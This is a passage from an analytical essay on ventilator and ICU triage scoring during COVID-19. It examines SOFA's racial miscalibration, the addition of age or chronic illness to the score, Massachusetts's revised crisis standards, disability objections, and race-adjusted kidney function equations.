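These counts are probably too high. Under the Pennsylvania protocol, the 2,601 extra stays are those with scores of 6 or 7. By the paper's figures, about 9% of them ended in death, compared with 11% for White patients with the same scores and 4% for White patients in the top tier. SOFA did overstate the risk of these Black patients, but a hospital trying to save the most lives would not rank all of them level with White patients who scored 0 to 5. The method equalises the average death rate of everyone who gets a bed, whereas a fair ranking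 depends on the patients closest to the cutoff. The pattern was also uneven, since at scores of 9 to 11 a slightly higher share of Black patients than White patients died (26% against 24%), though that difference could be chance.

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) found a similar error in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, a study of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 other hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In their simulation, SOFA wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest priority group.

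*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reported more reassuring results. At two American hospitals during the pandemic, White patients made up 64% of the top priority group and 61% of the bottom one, while Black patients made up 29% and 28%. Miller and colleagues object that this compares only priority assignments, not survival. The New York tiers in Miller and colleagues' own data pass the same test, with 83% of White stays and 82.5% of Black stays in the top tier. Equal shares in each tier are fair only if patients in the same tier have similar chances of survival regardless of race.

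### Creatinine, age and the route into intensive care

The most likely cause is SOFA's kidney component, which is based largely on creatinine. Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with equal kidney function. They are also more likely to have chronic kidney disease. In the Miller data, 20% of Black patients and 12% of White patients had a history of kidney disease. Suppose a patient scores 7, and two of those points come from chronic kidney disease. Those two points move the patient from Pennsylvania's top tier to the second, although the present illness is no worse.

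When Miller and colleagues examined the six organs separately, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points, but 9% higher odds than White patients with the same clotting points. The lungs, liver, heart and brain showed no clear difference. Ashana and colleagues found that removing creatinine from SOFA reduced the racial error. But creatinine also reveals sudden kidney failure, so a score without it loses some information about the present illness. Another possible remedy, correcting the creatinine reading according to a patient's race, is disputed.

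A second explanation is that Black patients in the Miller data were younger, averaging 57 years old compared with 64 or 65 for White patients, and younger people tend to survive a given degree of organ failure better. Adding age would remove the error if age fully explained it, but a racial gap remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and the diagnosis on admission. The gap also remained when they excluded patients with limits on their treatment, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, which were more common among White patients.

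The remaining gap may come from how people reach intensive care in the first place. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in about a million Australian admissions, and Black with White patients in 38,844 admissions at a Boston hospital. In Boston, 0.8 percentage points more White patients died. The researchers split that difference into three parts:

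- Black patients were 6.3 years younger on average. Differences in age and sex account for 1.1 points of extra deaths among White patients.
- Black patients had more chronic illness and more emergency admissions. This works the other way and takes off 1.3 points.
- The last 1.0 point remains between Black and White patients who were alike in age, chronic illness, diagnosis and severity.

Indigenous Australians had the same unexplained advantage of 0.5 points, although their overall death rate was higher. Plečko and colleagues think a genetic cause is unlikely, because the two populations have very different ancestry and the advantage appeared in medical admissions but not in surgical ones. They suggest that people with poor access to a family doctor end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have controlled, while patients with better access are admitted with similar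 conditions only when they are severe. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, and their survival advantage tended to be larger in the age and admission groups where they were most over-represented. That correlation was moderate (0.45) and doesn't rule out other causes.

Poor access to care could also have the opposite effect. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, studied 2,320 patients in a Connecticut-based hospital system. Twenty percent of Black patients had a SOFA score of 6 or more in the first 24 hours, compared with 14% of White patients and 11% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and chronic illness, Black patients still had about 1.5 times White patients' odds of such a score. Creatinine may explain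 the difference, but the researchers lean towards the explanation that past discrimination leads Black patients to arrive later and sicker. In that case, the high scores would be accurate, and the unfairness would have occurred before the patients arrived.

Tolchin and colleagues did not compare deaths at equal scores, so their data cannot show whether SOFA exaggerates Black patients' illness or measures it correctly. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher SOFA scores for Black COVID-19 patients than for White patients in the health system it covers, but the Black patients did not die significantly more often. This fits a score that exaggerates their illness better than an accurate one.

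### Building a score from age and SOFA

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested whether age would improve the ranking. They collected data on 7,660 adults who received life support at 22 hospitals in three health systems in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. None of these hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the data reflect care without ventilator rationing.

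Life support included drugs to maintain blood pressure, breathing support through a tube or a mask, and oxygen for patients whose lungs were failing badly. The researchers sampled the patients so that 90% had tested positive for COVID-19, as might happen in a severe surge. They divided each patient's stay into episodes, which ended when the patient had been off life support for more than eight hours. They counted an episode as a death if the patient died in intensive care or went to a hospice.

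Researchers built the score on 3,634 patients from 12 hospitals in and around Chicago and tested it on 4,026 patients from ten hospitals in and around St Louis. Testing at different hospitals matters because a score usually does best on the patients used to build it.

The starting point was a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log odds of death = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × SOFA.

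Only the order of patients matters for triage. Dividing by *c*, dropping the constant and counting age from 18 all leave the order unchanged, which gives a simpler score:

(*b*/*c*) × (age − 18) + SOFA = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA.

At the same SOFA score, each additional ten years of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.36, as much as 2.6 additional SOFA points did. These figures imply that one SOFA point raised the odds by only about 13%.

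The new score gives age a great deal of weight. It ranks a patient with a SOFA score of 6 behind a patient with a score of 9 who is at least 12 years younger. In the St Louis data, the middle half of SOFA scores ran from 4 to 7, a difference equivalent to less than 12 years of age, so age would often outweigh organ failure. But an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 2 gets 18.1 points and still ranks ahead of a 50-year-old with a score of 11, who gets 19.3.

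### How much better the ranking became

In St Louis, the score with age had an AUC of 0.62, against 0.54 for SOFA alone. SOFA grouped into the New York tiers had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for the score with age, but the results section reports 0.62 for St Louis and 0.66 for Chicago, where the researchers built the score.

An AUC of 0.62 is still low, because it means about three in eight pairs are ranked in the wrong order. SOFA alone did unusually badly in St Louis, perhaps because many more patients there had the maximum points for the brain component. Hermsen and colleagues suggest that future scores might weigh the six organs separately or drop SOFA.

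Calibration by age improved much more. The researchers first adjusted both models to the lower overall death rate in St Louis (14%, compared with 23% in Chicago), so that any remaining errors would be specific to particular groups.

| Age group, St Louis | Average SOFA score | Deaths predicted by SOFA alone | Observed deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 6.25 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 5.30 | 14% | 31% |

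Patients under 40 had worse SOFA scores than the older patients but died at about a sixth of the rate. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds and must choose between 100 patients from each age group, all of whom would die without a bed. Based on average scores, SOFA would give the beds to the older patients, and 69 would live. If the younger patients got the beds, 95 would live. Real shortages rarely involve a choice between only the very young and the very old, so estimating how many lives would be saved in practice requires simulating different mixes of patients and numbers of beds.

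The 31% figure includes patients who went to a hospice, some of whom may have died because they, their families or their doctors decided to stop treatment. If such decisions are more common at 85 than at 35, a score trained on these records will count them as evidence of a poor prognosis. An older patient who wants full treatment would then lose priority partly because treatment was stopped for others of the same age.

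SOFA-2, the 2025 update, still has a problem with age. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied it to 64,015 intensive care admissions in Boston. It predicted too many deaths among patients aged 18 to 44 and too few among those aged 75 and over. Among patients with a score of 10, 19% of the younger group and 25% of the older group died. The AUC fell from 0.85 in the youngest group to 0.72 in the oldest, so the score was worse at distinguishing older patients who would live from those who would die. Adding points for age does not solve this, because it lowers the priority of every 80-year-old by the same amount, including those who would have recovered.

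### How little age corrected the racial error

Counting age made the score only slightly more accurate for Black patients. Some improvement was expected because Black patients in intensive care are younger on average. The table shows predicted and observed deaths per episode of life support.

| Group (patients) | Observed | SOFA alone | SOFA with age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, White (1,446) | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
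| Chicago, Black (1,204) | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Chicago, Hispanic (687) | 20.8% | 22.3% | 19.9% |
| St Louis, White (2,191) | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| St Louis, Black (1,313) | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| St Louis, Hispanic (58) | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

In St Louis, SOFA alone overstated Black patients' risk of death by 1.6 percentage points, and adding age cut this to 1.4. The error for Hispanic patients fell more, from 4.3 points to 3.0, but there were only 58 of them. The larger Hispanic group in Chicago is better evidence, and there SOFA alone overstated risk by 1.5 points, while the score with age understated it by 0.9. For patients in the remaining racial and ethnic groups in St Louis, adding age made the prediction worse.

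The gain looks somewhat larger when groups are compared with each other, as they are in a ranking. In St Louis, SOFA alone overstated Black patients' risk while understating White patients' risk by 0.8 points, which together put Black patients at a disadvantage of 2.4 points. Adding age reduced the disadvantage from 2.4 to 1.7 points in St Louis and from 6.1 to 3.5 points in Chicago. The remaining overstatement of Black patients' risk in St Louis is equivalent to roughly one SOFA point, or four years of age.

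This agrees with the other evidence that age explains only part of the racial error. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 166,751 patients to examine two established scores that already include age. Both overestimated deaths in every group, but by different amounts. APACHE IVa also counts chronic illness and the diagnosis on admission. For every 100 deaths it predicted in each group, 76 White, 73 Hispanic and 67 Black patients died. The gap was wider for OASIS, with 81 deaths per 100 predicted among White patients, 68 among Black patients and 64 among Hispanic patients.

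Sarkar and colleagues suggest that organ-failure scores treat all patients as if they had the same healthy baseline. If a patient's creatinine or bilirubin was already high before the present illness, the score overestimates how much the illness has raised it. Knowing the patient's usual levels would help, and age is a poor substitute.

SOFA-2 may have a smaller racial error. Ellen and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between the racial groups they could identify, and the score did not overestimate the risk of death more for Black patients than for White ones. But the hospital had no record of race for 14% of patients, who accounted for 28% of all deaths. If Black or White patients were overrepresented in that group, the comparison could change.

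### Age as evidence of survival

Many American states removed age from their protocols after federal civil rights officials objected to its use. Hermsen and colleagues want it back, and their moral case rests only on the premise that triage should save the most lives. They treat age as evidence of a patient's chance of survival, like a platelet count. Their score does not consider how long a patient will live after leaving hospital or how much a young life is worth. They also argue that leaving age out is biased against younger patients who would be more likely to survive if given a bed.

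The usual objection to adding age is that people of every age have equal worth, but a rule that ranks patients by organ failure also turns away people of equal worth. If it is acceptable to refuse someone a ventilator because patients with failing livers tend to die, the objector has to explain why it is wrong to refuse someone because patients aged 85 tend to die. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, has an example of the objection from Spain, where the health ministry rejected priority for people who have lived fewer years on the grounds that it violated equal human dignity. The ministry was rejecting a claim about what old people deserve, which Hermsen and colleagues do not make.

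A failing liver is part of a patient's present illness, whereas age does not directly measure health. Two 80-year-olds can differ enormously in health. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, a 2025 study of intensive care decisions, found only a moderate correlation between chronological and biological age. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 review on very old patients, concludes that age can justify exclusion only through its connection with prognosis. It recommends judging patients by a combination of frailty, chronic illness, organ function and how well they functioned before admission.

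That would be preferable if hospitals had this information. In an emergency they always know roughly how old a patient is, but they may have no record of frailty or past diagnoses. Age may also still predict death after a score includes these better measures. *Age equality in UK healthcare policy and decision-making*, a 2026 review, asks whether the extra accuracy would then justify unequal treatment, given the risk of reinforcing the stigma attached to old age. Planners can't answer that from an AUC alone. They might reasonably accept the use of age if it saved ten more lives in a hundred, but refuse it if it saved only one.

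Much of the reaction in 2020 to using age in triage concerned stigma. In a BMJ debate with the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, his opponent warned that giving priority to the young would compound existing injustice and could look like a cull of elderly people. Caplan agreed that no patient should have to fear being refused care because of a morally irrelevant trait, but he did not accept that age is always irrelevant.

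Fairness also depends on how a rule uses age. *COVID-19: a plea to protect the older population* quotes a 2020 recommendation in which Italy's society of intensive care doctors accepted that hospitals might eventually have to set an age limit for intensive care. Under a limit of 80, a hospital would refuse a healthy 81-year-old even if it had beds free for 79-year-olds. According to *Age in the Time of COVID-19*, the American Geriatrics Society opposed using age to exclude anyone from care. A score that adds points for each year of age does not exclude anyone outright, but it can have nearly the same effect in a severe shortage, when no patient with a high total gets a bed.

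### Years already lived

Other arguments for counting age would apply even if old and young patients had the same chance of survival. The best known is the "fair innings" argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket. The health economist Alan Williams, quoted in *One and done?*, held that it is always a misfortune to die while wanting to go on living, but that "it is not a tragedy to die in old age." On this view, it is fair to give a 25-year-old priority over an 80-year-old, who has already had the years that the younger patient would lose by dying.

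Supporters of using age disagree about how it should count. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* contrasts two versions. The philosopher John Harris sets a threshold of 70 and gives everyone below it an equal claim, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would rank equally. The other version always prefers the younger patient. A third view, which *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* calls the "life projects" principle, favours young to middle-aged people so that they can finish raising children or building a career.

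Few guidelines adopted any of this. *Systemising triage* reports that the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society preferred younger patients only when clinical priority was similar, and that guidelines from Canada and Pakistan contained similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee, like Spain, rejected the idea. Using age as a tie-breaker causes few additional deaths, because it applies only when patients' prospects are about equal.

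One objection to a fair-innings rule is that years lived are a crude measure of how much a person has had from life. The rule treats someone who reaches 75 after decades of poverty, illness or discrimination as having had their share. In *Allocating Scarce Life-saving Resources*, Persad and Joffe (2021) argue that priority for younger patients narrows health disparities, because people at risk of dying young are more likely to come from disadvantaged groups. The ages in the Miller and Plečko data partly support this, since Black and Indigenous patients arrive in intensive care years younger than others. The objection still holds for older members of those groups, who would lose priority under a rule that helped their group as a whole.

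Persad and Joffe also argue from prudence that a person planning their own life would rather have a life-saving treatment available when young than when old, because they would gain more from it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* makes a related argument that people choosing a rule without knowing whether they would be the patient aged 20 or the one aged 60 would save the 20-year-old, who has roughly 60 years ahead, over the 60-year-old, who has roughly 20.

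Taken literally, this reasoning supports far more than a tie-breaker. It amounts to saving the most years of life, which can mean choosing a younger patient who is less likely to survive. A hospital that followed it would save fewer people. Those who accept Hermsen and colleagues' premise that triage should save the most lives therefore have reason to reject it.

*Systemising triage* sets out how defenders of age-based rules answer the charge of discrimination. They argue that everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young treats each person the same over a whole life, unlike a rule based on race or sex. This argument works best for a permanent rule, because if a rule is adopted in the middle of a pandemic, people who are 80 today lose priority without having benefited from the rule at 30.

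Doctors also take age into account when no written rule tells them to. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* describes a study of intensive care decisions in which chronological age was the only factor significantly linked to refusal of admission. The British review found that clinicians often rely on age when they lack more precise information, sometimes against official guidance. A published weight such as 0.26 would let outsiders see and challenge how much age counts. A doctor could still count age against an older patient a second time, so a hospital that adopted the weight would also have to check who received the beds.

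## Does adding chronic illness save more lives, and who loses priority?

Massachusetts added chronic illness to SOFA in April 2020, and the rule lasted 13 days, even though chronic illness might seem easier to defend than age because it is a medical fact about a patient in a way that age is not.

### How Massachusetts scored chronic illness

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published on 7 April 2020, scored each adult by adding points for the SOFA score to points for chronic illness.

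| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOFA score | under 6 | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 | over 12 |
| Chronic illness | – | major, with a substantial impact on long-term survival | – | severe, death likely within a year |

Patients with no such illness got no illness points. Totals ran from 1 to 8, and patients with lower totals had priority. Those with 1 to 3 points formed the top tier, those with 4 or 5 the middle tier and those with 6 to 8 the lowest.

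The guidance did not name the illnesses, so each hospital had to decide what "major" meant. The two Miami hospitals in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* used almost the same points but listed the illnesses. Their 2-point illnesses included moderate dementia, moderate lung disease, fairly advanced heart failure and end-stage kidney disease. Diabetes was not on the list, so it affected a patient's score only through the damage it did to other organs.

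A patient with badly failing lungs (4 SOFA points) who needs a low dose of a drug to maintain blood pressure (3 points) has a SOFA score of 7. The Massachusetts table converts that score to 2 points, which puts the patient in the top tier. If the same patient has had diabetes for decades, has no kidney function and depends on dialysis, their creatinine is above 5 mg/dL even without a new illness. This adds 4 SOFA points and brings the score to 11, which converts to 3 points. The kidney disease adds another 2, and the total of 5 puts the patient in the middle tier. The rule has counted the same kidney disease twice, once in the SOFA score and once as a chronic illness, although the new illness is no worse.

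### Why the state changed the rule

Two days after publication, a member of Congress and the Black and Latino Legislative Caucus warned state leaders that the standards would penalise people of colour, who have more chronic illness, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *Experts Optimistic Crisis Care Standards Won’t Be Activated*. On the same day, disability advocates sent the governor a letter listing changes they believed federal law required (Center for Public Representation, 2020). Robert Truog, a Harvard bioethicist on the committee that wrote the standards, said its members "quickly realized that we needed to make a change."

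On 20 April the Massachusetts Department of Public Health revised its triage guidance. A patient now got 2 points only if an underlying condition made death likely within five years, and 4 if it made death likely within one. A diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, heart failure or dementia no longer earned points by itself, and a triage officer who was unsure of the prognosis was to give none. The department said that ignoring long-term life expectancy would soften the effect of disparities caused by social inequity.

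The revision also narrowed the top tier from 1–3 points to 1–2, which partly offset the first change. Under the original rule, a patient with a SOFA score under 6 and a major illness had 3 points and stayed in the top tier. Under the revision, fewer patients got illness points, but anyone who did was excluded from the top tier.

In October 2020, after adding disability advocates to the committee, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health issued a third version that dropped the five-year category. It counted only death likely within a year, and two physicians had to agree on that prognosis with a high degree of confidence. It also capped creatinine points at 2 on the SOFA score for patients with known chronic kidney disease. The table applies all three versions to the dialysis patient, assuming doctors expect them to live more than five years if they recover.

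| Version | SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Points for illness | Total | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | 11 | 3 | 2 | 5 | middle |
| 20 April | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 | middle |
| 20 October | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | top |

The April revision removed the patient's illness points, but creatinine kept the patient in the middle tier. A triage officer could perhaps have discounted the creatinine under a general clause about impairments that predate the illness, but the text gave only speech disabilities and long-term ventilation as examples. Only a change to SOFA put the patient level with someone who had healthy kidneys, and most of the protesters had not been complaining about SOFA.

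### Leaving hospital alive, and living for years afterwards

A patient with advanced heart failure may be less likely to survive the present illness, and is also likely to die sooner after recovering from it. The points for chronic illness reflected both effects, but only the first should matter to planners who want to save the most lives. Massachusetts at first wanted to save years of life too, so it used SOFA to estimate the chance of leaving hospital alive and chronic illness to estimate survival afterwards.

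Suppose two patients have the same chance of surviving on a ventilator, but one would probably live another 20 years and the other, who has severe diabetes, another 8. Choosing the first saves more years of life but not more lives. Adding points for chronic illness to a triage score cannot reduce deaths in a shortage if the points only separate patients like these.

The state gradually gave up on saving the most years of life. The October version rested mainly on saving the most lives and counted duration of benefit only "to a limited extent". With a shorter prediction horizon, fewer people lose priority for an illness they could live with for years. But one-year predictions aren't necessarily more reliable than five-year ones. Researchers mostly tested these rules against deaths in hospital or within weeks, so their results provide little evidence on whether illness points save years of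 life.

### What happened when hospitals scored their patients

Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied six Boston-area hospitals that scored their intensive care patients in April and May 2020, when they feared running out of beds. The hospitals never had to ration. The records cover 498 adults, 79 of them Black.

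Twelve of the Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest tier, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant (*P* = 0.046), and would not have been if one of the 12 had been in a higher tier. The difference between Black patients and White patients alone, 8.4% of whom were in the lowest tier, was not statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for the part of the score that was responsible. The table shows the share of patients who got the maximum of 4 points on each part.

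| Part of the score | Black patients | All other patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOFA | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| Chronic illness (until 27 April) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Life expectancy (from 28 April) | 20.4% | 15.2% |

None of these gaps was statistically significant. Small differences in SOFA and in illness can add up to a larger difference in the total, but it is hard to say more with so few patients. COVID-19 may also explain part of the difference, since 72% of Black patients had it, compared with 32% of White patients. The researchers found no difference in tier by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it, though these comparisons included even fewer patients.

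The share of patients given 4 points on this part of the score, the heaviest penalty, doubled from 8% (19 of 230) to 16% (43 of 268) after the hospitals replaced the list of illnesses that protesters had blamed. Before the change, nurses ranked each patient's illnesses from the medical record, and afterwards the attending physician judged whether the patient was likely to live more than one year and more than five. Physicians may have known things the records left out, or they may have been more pessimistic. The two groups were also made up of different patients, which may explain some of the increase.

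The result was different at the Miami hospitals, where medical students scored each of 1,127 patients daily between May and July 2020. The lowest tier included 25 of 323 Black patients and 55 of 711 White patients, or 7.7% of each group. After adjustment for age, sex, income, insurance and other factors, Black patients' scores averaged 1.00 times those of White patients, with a plausible range of 0.89 to 1.12.

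In the Miami study, adding illness points to SOFA moved 10% of patients up in the tiers and 16% down. The figures were nearly the same for White patients (10% up and 16% down) and Black patients (8% and 16%), while Hispanic patients moved down less often than others (14% against 20%).

The Miami study was larger, and a gap as wide as Boston's would probably have shown up in it. But its patients differed from Boston's. Miami included people on ordinary COVID-19 wards, and 69% of its patients never left the top tier. The median age of Black patients in Miami was also about two years lower than that of White patients, while the difference in Boston was one year. Chronic illness accumulates with age, so even a small age gap could hide some of the effect. Together, the results suggest that illness points do not always lower Black patients' priority, and that a hospital would have to check its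 own patients to find out whether they do. Even equal shares in each tier would not prove the rule fair, as Miller and colleagues pointed out.

### The score against 10,000 lotteries

Riviello and colleagues also estimated how many more people would have died if ventilators had run short. They took the 244 patients who had been on a ventilator and assumed that anyone denied one would have died. Excess deaths were the patients who actually survived but would not have received a ventilator. For comparison, they ran 10,000 lotteries with the same number of ventilators and averaged the results.

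| Shortage | Excess deaths, score | Excess deaths, lottery | Score: Black patients | Score: all others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe (140 of 244 turned away) | 76 | 88 | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 58 of 203 (28.6%) |
| Milder (30 of 244 turned away) | 8 | 23 | 2 of 41 (4.9%) | 6 of 203 (3.0%) |

The score saved more lives than the lottery in both shortages, although its advantage of 12 lives in the severe shortage could have been chance. The two lottery figures are slightly inconsistent. If turning away 140 patients at random causes 88 deaths, turning away 30 should cause about 19, not 23. Even with 19 deaths under the lottery, the score would still save 11 more people in the milder shortage.

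In the severe shortage, Black patients had a much higher rate of excess deaths than everyone else, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. In the milder shortage, the difference was two patients against six. The researchers found no consistent pattern, within any racial group, in whether the score or the lottery led to fewer excess deaths, so the lottery did not reliably help Black patients.

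These simulations compare the whole score with chance. They do not show what chronic illness added, because the researchers did not also run SOFA alone. Measuring that requires putting the same patients through rules with and without chronic illness, as *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* did for protocols including Maryland's and Colorado's.

### A modest gain in accuracy

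In *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*, Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) used the records of 2,272 adults with COVID-19 on ventilators across the United States. They compared SOFA scores grouped into bands, the same bands with points added for chronic illness, and ungrouped SOFA scores. Adding chronic illness modestly improved predictions of death, but that version predicted deaths somewhat less well for Black patients than for White patients.

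Riviello and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. When a group is ranked less accurately, the beds it gets are less likely to go to the members who would survive, so the group benefits less from the ranking even if it is not pushed down the list.

Part of the improvement from adding chronic illness may come from ranking patients more finely. SOFA in four bands sorts patients into only four ranks, while adding 0, 2 or 4 points for chronic illness sorts them into eight. A finer ranking usually has a higher AUC if the extra distinctions carry any information. A hospital that then groups the eight totals into three tiers loses much of that gain.

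### What happens when patients tie

Ties are common under rules like these. In the Boston records, the cut-offs imply that 104 ventilated patients were in the top tier, 110 in the middle and 30 in the lowest, so two patients picked at random would share a tier about 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 43% for the New York patients whom Walsh and colleagues studied, and 54% for Miami, where many patients were in the top tier.

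When beds run out within a tier, the tie-breaker rather than the score determines who gets one. Suppose 50 beds are left for 100 patients in the same tier. Half are under 50 and have an 80% chance of surviving, and half are over 65 and have a 50% chance. A lottery saves about 33 people, some from each group. Giving priority to the younger patients saves 40, but none of the older patients gets a bed. A hospital that breaks ties this way has an age rule in practice, even though its score does not include age.

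The first Massachusetts guidance broke ties by age band, with children first and people over 80 last, and then by lottery. It let each hospital decide whether patients were tied only if they had the same total score or whenever they were in the same tier. Under the wider definition, a 45-year-old with 3 points would go ahead of a 70-year-old with 1 point, although another passage told hospitals to go by the total within a tier. Miami's tie-breakers started with illnesses that affect short-term recovery, then age and essential work in health care, and only then the actual score. Two hospitals could therefore use the same points table and give beds to quite different people.

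Adding chronic illness can reduce the number of ties, but it can also create ties between patients with very different prognoses. In the Massachusetts table, a patient with a SOFA score of 4 who will probably die of cancer within a year gets 5 points, the same as a patient with a SOFA score of 11 and heart failure that may not kill them for several years. The first is likely to survive the present illness but not for long, while the second may not survive it. Treating them as equal assumes a particular trade-off between saving lives and saving years of life. The committee chose that trade-off, whereas Hermsen and colleagues estimated their weight for age from patients' records.

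The October guidance made tie-breaking less dependent on age. Hospitals first compared patients' total scores, then considered any substantial difference in their chances of surviving the present illness, if two physicians agreed on it. In judging those chances, they could use age only as evidence about the individual patient. Children still went ahead of adults, and a lottery settled any remaining ties.

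### Does chronic illness record past injustice?

The best argument against illness points does not depend on the score being inaccurate. Pria Anand, a neurologist who was treating COVID-19 patients at a public hospital in Boston, made it in *Algorithms of Inequality* (2020). Black Americans are 60% more likely than White Americans to have a diagnosis of diabetes and 2.8 times as likely to have end-stage kidney disease. Anand attributes this to poverty, poor access to care and discrimination. A patient who could not get insulin or regular check-ups is more likely to develop complications, and a rule that counts the complications then gives that patient less chance of a ventilator. The first injustice becomes the reason for the next. (Anand believed that Massachusetts had avoided scoring chronic illness directly, which was not so under the 7 April table, and aimed this criticism mainly at Colorado's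 protocol.)

Riviello and colleagues accept that this could happen even if a score predicted death perfectly for every group. When the committee presented its revision, Edward Bernstein, an emergency physician on the state's Public Health Council, asked how the state would protect people with chronic diseases "that were put on them and are unfair", and why it did not simply use a lottery. Emily Rubin, a critical care doctor on the committee, replied that there was fairly broad agreement that how long a patient would benefit mattered to some degree. Truog added that the likely alternative was first come, first served, and that this would be unfair.

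A stronger reply is that ignoring prognosis leads to more deaths among the people the objection aims to protect. In the earlier example of 100 beds, when group B, which had suffered the injustice, had 50 of them, 38 of its patients lived if the hospital treated the healthier ones first and 34 lived if it drew lots.

But this reply only shows that a hospital should use prognosis to choose among B's own patients. It doesn't show how many beds B should have, and in the same example a single list for everyone left B with two fewer survivors than the lottery did. Someone who thinks injustice caused B's illnesses can accept ranking within B and still object to the single list. To meet both concerns, a rule must rank by prognosis and then correct for disadvantage. Riviello and colleagues suggest an equity weight of this kind, which could be based on race or on a stand-in such as neighbourhood.

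The injustice argument is also much stronger against counting years of life than against counting lives. If diabetes has taken ten years from someone's life expectancy but has not changed their chance of surviving the present illness, a rule that maximizes life-years counts those lost years against them when ventilators are allocated, without saving more lives. If the diabetes has reduced their chance of surviving the present illness, giving them the ventilator anyway means that someone else probably dies, and that person may be poor or Black too. The state addressed the first problem by moving away from life-years, but it could not remove the second without giving up on saving the most lives.

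### The disability objection

All three versions of the Massachusetts guidance barred triage teams from considering disability. But the original committee had no member who specifically represented disabled people, according to WBUR's *Thinking Through The Unthinkable* (2020). Bill Henning, who directed the Boston Center for Independent Living, welcomed the ban but doubted that it would keep long-standing bias out of doctors' decisions.

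Some of the problem came from SOFA itself. It measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. An alert person who has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15, which adds 2 SOFA points, the same as a moderate loss of consciousness. If the person's other organs added 5 points, those 2 would raise their total under the Massachusetts table from 1 to 2. Under the April revision, hospitals were not to add points for impairments that predated the illness unless they directly affected survival, and the October version added provisions for interpreters and assistive technology.

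Life expectancy is harder to correct. Some disabilities shorten life without making a person less likely to survive pneumonia, so any points for long-term prognosis fall more heavily on disabled people. In its defence, the department said in April that organ allocation already counts near-term duration of benefit, and that the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, had not recommended against this in its report on transplants. But an organ can last for decades in one patient, while most patients are off a ventilator within weeks. The number of lives saved with ventilators depends more on how long each patient needs one than on how long they live afterwards.

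Every version of the state's guidance also told triage teams not to consider a patient's future use of resources, and the October version specifically barred refusing a disabled person a ventilator because they might need it for longer. Ignoring expected time on a ventilator saves fewer lives, because in 120 days one ventilator can treat 15 people who need it for eight days each but only eight people who need it for 15 days. In the Boston hospitals, the median time was eight days for White patients and 15 days for Black patients, so a rule that counted expected time would have saved more people there but pushed Black patients further down the list.

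## Should race itself be an input?

SOFA overstates Black patients' risk of death relative to White patients', and adding age corrected only part of the error. The most direct remedy would be to enter each patient's race into the score. The New York and Massachusetts protocols don't do this, but doctors have adjusted other tests for race for decades, including two that help decide who gets an organ transplant.

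### One patient's kidneys

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, age and sex. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the rate falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Waiting time counts towards priority, and the average wait is three to five years.

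For a man whose creatinine, *C*, is above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation that most laboratories used after 2009 was

eGFR = 141 × (*C* / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black.

An older equation multiplied by 1.210. Researchers had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others and put it down to greater muscle mass, which HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls a historic misconception and stereotype. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new equation, fitted without race:

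eGFR = 142 × (*C* / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

Take a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL.

| Equation | eGFR if recorded as Black | eGFR if recorded as any other race | Creatinine at which he reaches 20 |
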